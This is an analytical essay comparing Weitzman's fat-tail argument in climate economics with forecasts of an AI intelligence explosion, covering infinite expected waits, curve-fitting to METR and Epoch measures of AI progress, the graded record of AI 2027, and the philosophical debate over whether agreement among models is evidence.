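Statisticians call a tail fat when its probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially, and thin otherwise. More data move the problem further into the tail but do not remove it. When η is 2 and n + k is 20, the contributions to the average shrink as consumption falls, and start to grow only once it is below about 1/22,000 of its expected level. When n + k is 100, they start to grow only after consumption has fallen by a factor of more than 10²¹. The result does not require the starting distribution to be normal. It would hold even if outcomes could only lie within a fixed range, as long as nobody knew how wide the range was.

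Weitzman did not think people would pay an infinite price. He assumed a floor on consumption, below which people die, and tied it to the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this value from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is 1 percent of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 percent. The dismal theorem states that, for any fixed amount of data, the average grows without limit as this value rises. Weitzman thought the value for a whole civilisation must be far higher than for one life, but that nobody knew how much higher.

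His climate figures are rough. He used 22 studies to estimate a 5 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by more than 7 degrees, and a 1 percent chance of more than 10. He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming would release from permafrost and other natural stores. This adds only 0.067 to the feedback strength f, but because warming is 1.2/(1 − f), it raises 7 degrees to 11.5 and 10 degrees to 22.6. He rounded these to 10 and 20 degrees, and called the probabilities "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

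### Removing the infinity

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) accepts the theorem's claim that an unknown spread can produce a fat tail, though he knows of no data that could confirm one. He rejects its step from a fat tail to an infinite loss, because zero consumption usually means death, which is very bad but not infinitely bad.

In his example, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution for T with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, both set to give about a 10 percent chance of 4.5 degrees or more. With η at 2, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. He then caps that value beyond some level of loss. The table shows his model's results for several such levels, including the two floors Weitzman calculated.

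| The value of an extra unit stops rising when consumption reaches | Average, thin tail | Average, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 11% of normal | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| Zero (no stopping point) | 13.0 | Infinite |

Pindyck is right that any stopping point makes the average finite, and that with an early one the thin tail can even give the larger average. But the fat-tailed average ranges from 11 to 298 depending on the stopping point, which nobody can measure, while the thin-tailed average barely changes. This is the core of Weitzman's reply. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) calls infinity a "side show" and argues that the real problem is nonrobustness, because the answer depends on obscure details of how the tail is trimmed.

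Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, raised several objections to the theorem, including that its value function leads to absurd choices. If an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it cost $10 trillion, people would have to pay however small the probability of impact, even one in 10^1,000,000. He also pointed out that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would make the expected loss enormous but would not affect what anyone should do.

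Nordhaus also suggested a ceiling on warming, cutting off the distribution at around 12 degrees. In 400,000 years of Antarctic ice cores, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together, and a simple regression gives about 10.8 degrees of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. Because warming itself releases carbon dioxide, the regression overstates the effect of the gas and can serve as an upper bound. In Pindyck's example, consumption falls to 1 percent only at 99 degrees of warming, so this ceiling would eliminate the lower rows of the table. It would not settle the matter, because nobody knows how much people would lose at 10 or 12 degrees, and Weitzman had already argued that a limit on warming puts no limit on damage.

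Whether the average is infinite also depends on the form of the tail. Weitzman's fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, whereas Nordhaus applies one to consumption itself. If the probability that consumption C falls below c is proportional to c^a, the average of C^(−η) is finite whenever a is larger than η, so a fat tail alone isn't enough to make it infinite. If a is 3, each further tenfold fall in consumption is 1,000 times rarer than the one before. On Weitzman's form, that factor shrinks with each successive fall, and the average remains infinite given any finite amount of data.

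To estimate a, Nordhaus collected falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He got about 4.2 for falls of at least 15 percent, about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent, and 2.3 for a separate selection of the 30 largest disasters. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, only a risk aversion (η) of at least 4 would produce an infinite loss, and that people are normally less risk-averse than that. However, his draft adds 1 to the exponent, which is correct for a probability density but not for the cumulative distribution he estimated, so the threshold is 3. His conclusion holds for all these estimates if η is 2, but Pindyck regards an η of 3 as well within the consensus range, and at 3 the estimates from the worst disasters imply an infinite loss. Those estimates are also imprecise, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. None of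 the data describe a collapse of the whole world economy, in which no other country could trade or send aid.

Nordhaus also argued that averaging the 95th percentiles of Weitzman's 22 studies exaggerates the tail, since independent studies together pin down a quantity better than any one of them. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that most climate scientists would treat the studies as different models, not as repeated measurements from one model. He added that he would still find the numbers disturbing if his 5 percent were really 2 percent.

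Nordhaus's published reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), held that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. It also found no universal rule for when economists should use standard cost-benefit analysis. The two economists disagree less than their exchange suggests, since both think extreme outcomes can dominate an average even when it is finite. Quiggin's *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018) attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to the tail, among outcomes with a probability of at most 5 percent.

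### The expected wait for an explosion

Write ε for p − 1. When ε is above zero, the standard takeoff equation reaches infinity after a time

T = 1/(εg)

where g is the current growth rate of software. That is 16.65 months with the values of Chan and colleagues, and halving ε doubles it.

Now suppose that ε is uncertain. The wait is longer than t exactly when ε lies between 0 and 1/(gt). For large t this is a thin slice next to zero, and its probability is roughly its width multiplied by h, the probability density of ε at zero:

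P(T > t) ≈ h/(gt)

Doubling t halves the slice and so halves the probability. Dividing by the probability that ε is above zero restricts the calculation to cases that do explode, and the tail still falls as 1/t. The expected wait equals the area under the curve of P(T > t), and the area under 1/t out to infinity is infinite, so the expected wait is infinite even though every case included explodes.

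Li and colleagues proved this for a version of the equation in which improvements arrive at random times, but faster as capability rises. If r is known to be 1.386 and each improvement doubles capability, the mean wait in their model is 19 months, and 95 percent of explosions come within 32 months. The random arrivals therefore leave the mean finite, and only uncertainty about the exponent makes it infinite. Weitzman's argument has the same structure, because his average is finite if people know the spread of outcomes.

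Li and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to one of the published 90 percent intervals for r, 0.727 to 2.094. This gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. Among those cases the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15 percent of waits last more than five years, 7.4 percent more than ten, 3.7 percent more than 20, and 0.7 percent more than a century. Li and colleagues stress that the distribution is illustrative and that their figures are not forecasts.

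The mean wait depends on where waits are capped. If every wait of more than ten years counts as ten years, the mean is 31 months. With a cap of a century it is 51 months, and with a cap of a thousand years it is 71. Each tenfold increase in the cap adds about 20 months, so the mean grows without limit.

The next table repeats their calculation for the other two intervals that Ho and Whitfill estimated, with everything else unchanged. The last three columns cover only cases where r is above 1.

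| 90% interval for r | Chance that r is above 1 | Median wait | Chance of waiting over ten years | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 to 2.094 | 74% | 17.3 months | 7.4% | Infinite |
| 0.380 to 2.708 | 51% | 12.8 months | 6.8% | Infinite |
| 1.069 to 3.212 (language models) | 97% | 7.3 months | 1.4% | Infinite |

The interval for language models lies entirely above 1, but the mean wait is still infinite because the log-normal distribution puts some probability right next to 1. The mean could be finite only if the probability density fell to zero as r approached 1, and no measurement can establish that it does. An r of 1.01 gives a wait of 54 years and an r of 1.001 gives 536 years, but no study of past research could tell those two values apart.

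### What the two results share

Climate sensitivity and the wait have the same mathematical form, a fixed number divided by the distance to a critical value. Sensitivity is 1.2 divided by 1 − f, and the wait is 1/g divided by ε. Sensitivity exceeds s when f is within 1.2/s of 1, so if f has some probability density at 1, the chance of a sensitivity above s falls as 1/s. Weitzman cites a 2007 article by Roe and Baker that derives a fat tail for sensitivity in this way from a normal distribution for f. Measurements narrow the middle of such a distribution much more than the small part next to the critical value, and the average depends on that small part.

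In climate economics the tail contains the catastrophes, so an economist who cuts it off underestimates the danger. In the takeoff model the tail contains the slowest explosions. The mean wait is infinite, so a planner who relied on it would wrongly dismiss the risk of an early explosion. The illustrative distribution gives a 37 percent chance of one within 17.3 months, even counting the cases that never explode.

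Medians, other quantiles and the probability of an event by a given date remain well defined. If the 26 percent of cases that never explode count as infinite waits, the median wait is 27.5 months, which is the wait at the median value of r. The mean of a bounded quantity is also finite. For example, the present value of $1 payable on the date of the explosion has a finite mean because it always lies between zero and one dollar.

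Even a summary that exists can depend heavily on the assumed tail. Weitzman compared a normal and a Pareto distribution for climate sensitivity, each with a median of 3 degrees and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5. The chance of 10 degrees or more is 1.4 percent under the Pareto and about 7 in 10 million under the normal. Climate economists cannot just switch to medians, because the social cost of carbon under uncertainty is normally an expected value. AI forecasters mostly can, because people who ask when something will happen can use a median and a range.

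Whether the mean wait is infinite also depends on the milestone. Under the standard equation, the pace of progress reaches ten times its present level after 0.9T, so the mean wait for that milestone is infinite as well. But the mean wait for software to become 1,000 times better is less than 45 months among exploding cases, whatever the distribution of r. If r is barely above 1, growth is close to exponential and the wait is about 45 months, and a higher r shortens it.

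## Whether data can tell one curve from another

Medians and quantiles avoid the infinite averages, but they still depend on the probabilities a forecaster assigns to each value of r or form of the equation. Past measurements are the obvious source of these probabilities, but a close fit to them doesn't reliably show which form is right. A curve with more parameters usually follows old data more closely, including their errors, whether or not it describes the process. Statisticians therefore test curves out of sample. They fit each one to the early data, use it to predict the later data, and compare the prediction errors. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits of the same data.

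Suppose the true curve is the earlier hyperbola, which passes through 100 in year 0 and 200 in year 10 and gives 133 in year 5. An exponential fitted to years 0 and 5 predicts 178 for year 10, which is 11 percent too low, while a hyperbola fitted to the same two points predicts 200 exactly. But if someone measured year 5 with a 5 percent error and recorded 140, the exponential would predict 196 and the hyperbola 233, so the exponential would be closer to the true value of 200. By year 15 the curves would be easy to tell apart, because the exponential and hyperbola through the original points give 283 and 400, but only five years would remain before the singularity, down from ten in year 10.

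A curve that passes the test can also fail outside the years tested. The population hyperbola did well on von Foerster's own version, which imagined Charlemagne and Napoleon as the forecasters, but population growth stopped accelerating a few years after that test.

### Temperature and output

In *The GDP-Temperature Relationship*, the climate economists Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) tested whether data can distinguish between curves by estimating 800 plausible equations linking a country's temperature to its output. The equations differed in the curve they used for temperature, how they allowed for other trends, and whether they assumed that temperature affects the level of output or its growth.

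Pindyck criticized DICE over that last difference. Suppose output is 1 percent lower than usual in the first hot year. An equation in which heat affects the level of output and one in which it affects growth fit that year equally well. If heat affects the level, output recovers when the weather returns to normal, and a permanently hotter climate keeps it 1 percent lower. If heat affects growth, the loss never reverses and each hot year adds another, so 80 hot years leave output 55 percent lower.

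In cross-validation, a wide variety of the 800 equations predicted the held-out data about equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect. This is because a country's growth can change by several percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to the weather, and those changes make up most of every equation's prediction error.

The projections for 2100 differed widely. Among the best-performing growth equations, the 95 percent interval ran from an 84 percent loss of output to a 359 percent gain. Spread evenly over 80 years, that range is equivalent to annual growth between 2.3 percentage points lower and 1.9 points higher. The level equations centred on losses of 1 to 3 percent, close to the damage functions in the main integrated assessment models.

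Newell and colleagues got further by asking the narrower question of whether output rebounds in the years after a hot one. Results from the equations that included earlier years' temperatures suggested that heat affects the level of output. That evidence favours the smaller losses, but it comes from testing one feature of the mechanism, and ranking the equations by predictive accuracy would not have revealed it.

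Data errors can also produce a result that looks strong. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, used records from more than 1,600 regions to project a 19 percent loss of world income within 26 years regardless of future emissions, with a likely range of 11 to 29 percent. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) then reported in *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* that the result depended heavily on data from Uzbekistan. Without that country, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 percent to 23 percent.

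Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999 and allowed for shocks that neighbouring regions tend to share. Their range for mid-century widened to between 6 and 31 percent. They judged the changes too large for a correction and retracted the article in December 2025. The central estimate for mid-century changed much less than the projection for 2100, as one would expect, because small differences in an equation build up over time.

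### Tests for an economic singularity

Economists have applied similar tests to hyperbolic growth in the world economy, a closer parallel to the AI case. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Roodman fitted a hyperbolic equation with random shocks to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Because of the shocks, the equation gave a probability distribution for each new observation, and Roodman could check where in that distribution the real figure fell.

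The equation fitted most of the record well, but output in the early industrial period was higher than it implied, and growth in recent decades was lower. In the median projection, output reached infinity around 2047, a date Roodman did not take literally. The slow recent growth could be bad luck within a hyperbolic process or a sign that the process has changed, as population growth did in the 1960s. A few decades of data are not enough to tell which.

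*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) starts instead from a mechanism, in which information technology substitutes for other inputs well enough that growth takes off. Nordhaus worked out what else should be visible if that were happening, such as accelerating productivity growth and a rising capital share of income. Two of his seven tests favoured a coming singularity and five did not, and he concluded that it was not near. Such tests can detect a mechanism before the growth curve itself bends, but they depend on the assumed mechanism being right. A takeoff inside a few AI companies could also be well under way before it showed up in national accounts.

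### Eight curves and four measures of AI progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far for AI capabilities. It used METR's time horizon and three indices built from test scores: Epoch's own general index of capabilities, one for mathematics, and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line. Two more were lines that could change slope, either when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived or at a point estimated from the data. The other five accelerated smoothly, and the fastest was a hyperbola. For time horizons, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the logarithm, so a straight line means exponential growth.

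Epoch AI tested how well each curve would have forecast later models. It fitted the curve to the first few models, predicted every later one, then added one more model to the fitting data and started again. The main score was the average error over the six months after the fitting data ended. To see whether the ranking was stable, the researchers repeated the test with individual data points left out, a kind of check that would have flagged the Uzbekistan data. A curve stayed among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of those repetitions.

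Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, two straight lines fit best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Epoch AI's two explanations are that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies have not been training for, and that it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three accelerating measures also mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

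Progress sped up, but the form of the speed-up is still unclear. Epoch AI reported that several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well as the pair of lines did, and that it could not determine a growth rate. The pair of lines implies that the pace changed once and time horizons then grow exponentially at the new rate, while smooth acceleration implies that the pace is still rising. In the one-hour example, a horizon of one working year was 44 months away under exponential growth and 27 months away under smooth acceleration.

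A six-month score can't show which curve will hold over years, and the test ranks only the curves on its list. The list leaves out the shrinking-doublings curve from the April 2025 timelines model, in which the logarithm of the horizon rises as −ln(1 − t/T), and any curve that flattens smoothly towards a ceiling.

### What the task suite can resolve

METR itself fits an exponential, which it reports fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola for models released up to March 2025. It rejects a logistic curve because the trend has shown no slowing and because early data cannot show where a ceiling lies, a point titotal also made. Epoch AI's result a year later does not contradict METR's, since most reasoning models came out after METR's data ended.

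The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. These changes steepened the trend since 2023 and shortened its doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but that calculation had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models.

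The choice of period matters even more than the choice of suite. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite, so reaching 2,000 hours, or one working year, would take about 8.6 more doublings.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Time to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 4.6 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 3.1 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.1 years |

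All three rows are based on the assumption that growth is exponential. A forecaster who picks the last row accepts that the trend has changed but assumes it will not change again.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. METR treats the time a task takes people as known exactly, although for many tasks it rests on a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

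If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon moves by that factor and the slope of the trend stays the same. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of any milestone by about five months. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks, and the public data cannot rule this out.

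Measurements are weakest at the top of the range, where competing curves separate. Of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, with an upper end 2.3 times the central estimate. METR calls its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. In the one-hour example, when the curve with shrinking doublings reaches that limit, the curve with equal doublings has reached about 11 hours. That ratio of 1.5 is well inside the error of a single measurement like the one for Claude Opus 4.5. Measuring several models together would narrow the error, but later models fall above the limit.

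Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### How late an explosion becomes visible

Better measurement would not remove the problem entirely. Li and colleagues asked how soon an observer with perfect measurements could tell an intelligence explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. The average wait between them stays constant under steady growth, but in an explosion each wait is on average a fixed proportion shorter than the last. The observer records the first n waits and then decides, accepting a 5 percent chance of error in either direction.

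Suppose each improvement doubles capability, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and the exponent is the one from Chan and colleagues. Each wait then averages 76 percent of the one before. The waits are random, and in this model their standard deviation is as large as their mean, so a second wait of 3.4 months instead of 4.5 would not be enough to show that the waits are shrinking. The ninth wait would average about half a month, which is hard to mistake for steady growth. An observer therefore needs nine improvements to tell the difference, and these take 17.3 months on average. The expected time left is then 1.7 months, or 9 percent of the 19 months expected at the start.

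| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left | Share of the original expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

Acceleration can be detected earlier when improvements are small, because many of them arrive every month and their random delays average out. By the theorem, if each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by a small amount ℓ, detection takes about 3.19/ℓ^(2/3) improvements. Acceleration that is eight times weaker per improvement therefore takes only four times as many improvements to detect. The gap between the two hypotheses widens with each improvement, so the later waits provide most of the evidence.

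Li and colleagues deliberately made the observer's task easier by assuming that it knows when the process started, how fast improvements arrived at first, and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. If it does not know the initial rate, their calculations suggest that it needs about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. In the doubling case, that is about 14 improvements, by which point 2 percent of the original time is left. If it does not know how strong the acceleration is, and the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements is enough. Real observers would also check after every improvement, which gives them more chances to raise a false alarm.

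The theorem's weak point is its reliance on the size of an improvement, which Li and colleagues acknowledge has no direct counterpart in real data. Depending on that size, the theorem gives 60 percent or 1 percent of the time as warning. A large model release contains hundreds of small improvements that researchers inside the company could track separately, although it might look like one big improvement.

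Knowing that an explosion has begun would still leave its date uncertain. If each improvement is a doubling and every parameter is known, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. As doublings get shorter, the range narrows in months but stays just as wide relative to the expected time left. A government that needs a year to prepare and wants a 95 percent chance of being ready would have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins with doublings of 4.5 months, which is already too late for that chance.

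### The record of *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, which they raised to about 0.75 in July after more data had come in.

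Results for individual predictions differ widely from the average. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Across individual predictions instead of categories, the mean is 0.75 and the median is 0.84, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure.

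METR's 80 percent time horizon, the central quantity in the timelines model, rose at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph that the forecasters first published. That graph contained an error, and its curve was not an actual run of the model. Someone judging the forecast by the graph would therefore have found it about 50 percent too fast, even though the model's code gave a forecast that was almost exactly right.

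Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the pace of progress in 2025 to project the takeoff. In the scenario, the takeoff fills 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. At 75 percent, without that allowance, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These projections stretch the scenario's curve evenly, so they assume its shape is right. The 2025 data could not test that assumption because nothing that year involved AI automating research.

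Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the benchmark time horizon as a measure of AI progress. He compared extrapolated time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes in their own research work. At 80 percent success, estimates of METR's horizon derived from Epoch's index were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios for the *AI 2027* scenario were over 100. A constant ratio would only delay the milestones; a ratio of 33 would delay them by about five doublings. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, a forecast that uses the benchmark's slope will overestimate real-world horizons by more each month.

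Most other forecasters, by contrast, underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies expected it to be slightly too fast. Todd found that his own March 2025 projections were also too low.

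Such an error can surface quickly. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes a forecast made early in 2026, which started from a horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a bit less than 20 hours for the end of the year. The forecaster raised this to 24 to allow for a faster recent trend, and within about a month judged the forecast too low.

The AI Futures Project revised its dates too. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the move came from new measurements. METR's new suite had a faster trend, which recent models had continued, and he cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, a number that no measurement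 determines, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the dates slightly and added other ways to set the requirement, partly because disagreement over the horizon's shape could lead to very different predictions.

### The acceleration of November 2026

In the summer of 2026 METR tried a more direct approach than fitting curves to public models. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate.

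According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the headline measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025 that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

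The estimate compares two straight lines with a break in October 2025, so it measures a change of pace but not whether the pace is still rising. The 95 percent interval covers errors within one such analysis. Varying the analysis gives a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, and its lower end is close to no acceleration.

If AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, drew the same figure from the report five days later. The forecasts they had published in August from their own model gave a speed-up that large by November 2026 a probability of less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group. They estimated that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although it had been behind the scenario on most others.

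The forecasters changed their dates sharply. Their main milestone was now the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance of reaching it before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

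These dates came from several calculations. Most of them extend a recent trend, and one reruns the AI Futures Model.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
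| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

For the first row, Lifland and colleagues did not change the model or its input ranges. They ran it many times and discarded every run that did not match METR's figure. This is a legitimate way to learn from data if the equations are right. The surviving runs are those in which unusual inputs produced a fast 2026. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. If the model missed the speed-up because an equation is wrong, the filter will have selected strange inputs that compensate for the error, and the forecast date will depend on them. Requiring the runs to match a second data point as well, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, made the forecast noticeably slower.

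Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model by examining changes to its inputs and its equations. One of their leading candidates concerns coding AI that has nearly reached the Automated Coder standard. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

Other researchers disagreed about what the acceleration meant. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on algorithms, so if only the algorithms sped up, they had to improve two to three times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on trend,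 labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research advances, which raises the speed-up needed to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of about 12 times in informal polls.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first accepted similar arithmetic but changed his mind. He rejects the assumption about experiments, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and METR had ruled out faster growth only in training compute. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives 1.24 times faster progress with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts the polls, because a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers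 than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was about 40 percent of headcount, which by Tadepalli's calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3.

Tadepalli expects experiments and AI assistance to be about equally important. Splitting the extra 0.9 evenly would reduce AI's contribution from 1.7 to about 1.45, which would fit the August model better. It would also weaken the case for a rapid takeoff, because better AI can feed back into research, but a company cannot keep doubling the growth of its chip supply. One weakness of his critique is that a survey at OpenAI may not describe Anthropic. The two accounts agree on how fast Anthropic's models improved but disagree about how much of the speed-up came from extra computing power for experiments and how much from AI's help to researchers.

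Internal records, such as monthly figures for the computing power used in experiments, could help settle this. Readers outside the company cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Access alone might not be enough, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

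## What it shows when different models agree

When forecasters cannot tell from the data which equations are right, they often check whether several different equations give the same date. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his forecast for the Automated Coder because three methods had given him nearly the same answer. Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether this kind of agreement is evidence.

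### Independent lies

Checking whether different models agree on a result is called robustness analysis, and the argument about it starts with an ecology paper, Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Levins observed that a complete model of a few interacting species might need a hundred equations and hundreds of parameters, many of them impossible to measure. Every usable model therefore contains false simplifications, and a modeller can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from one of the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a result that holds in all of them a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

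Levins's example was that species in an unpredictable climate evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. In one model, a species has a fixed total of fitness to spread over the conditions it may meet. Population growth multiplies from year to year, so a single year with zero fitness wipes the species out, and its best strategy is to spread its fitness in proportion to how often each condition occurs. If 60 percent of years are warm, 60 percent of its fitness should go to warm conditions. Levins reached the same result with a model that has only two environments and a set of possible body types. Both models assumed evolution would head for the best available option, and both ignored genetics, so he built another around a single gene with two variants and got the same result.

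Levins also gave a result that fails when the model changes. In the logistic equation dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, x is the population, r its maximum growth rate and K the number the environment can support. The equation implies that species with a higher r have smaller populations on average, because a higher r also makes the population fall faster when it exceeds K. But with an added term −px for outside predators, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. He concluded that nobody could assert the original result as a biological fact.

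### Orzack and Sober's objection

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models is not an observation and so cannot confirm anything about the world. If at least one of the models is known to be true, whatever they all imply is true. But if all of them are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. Levins, however, had recommended looking for agreement among models that are all partly false.

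Population forecasts show how models can agree and still be wrong. Suppose that in 1960 one forecaster had extended von Foerster's hyperbola and another had extended steady growth of 2 percent a year from 3 billion people. Both would have predicted that world population would pass 10 billion by 2023. The actual figure was 8.06 billion, because people chose to have smaller families, which neither curve allowed for.

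Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that calling a model simply true or false misses how modellers use it. Each model combines a common core, C, with a variable part, V, that the modeller adds for convenience. If C implies a result when combined with each of V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, and these cover every plausible alternative, then C implies the result by itself. If they cover only some, confidence that C implies the result should grow with the range they cover. Observations inform the choice of C and later test the predictions.

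I find no fault with the logic of this reply, but it does not show that C is true. In the population example, C is the assumption that growth per head does not fall. Both forecasters would have reasoned correctly from that assumption, but it was false.

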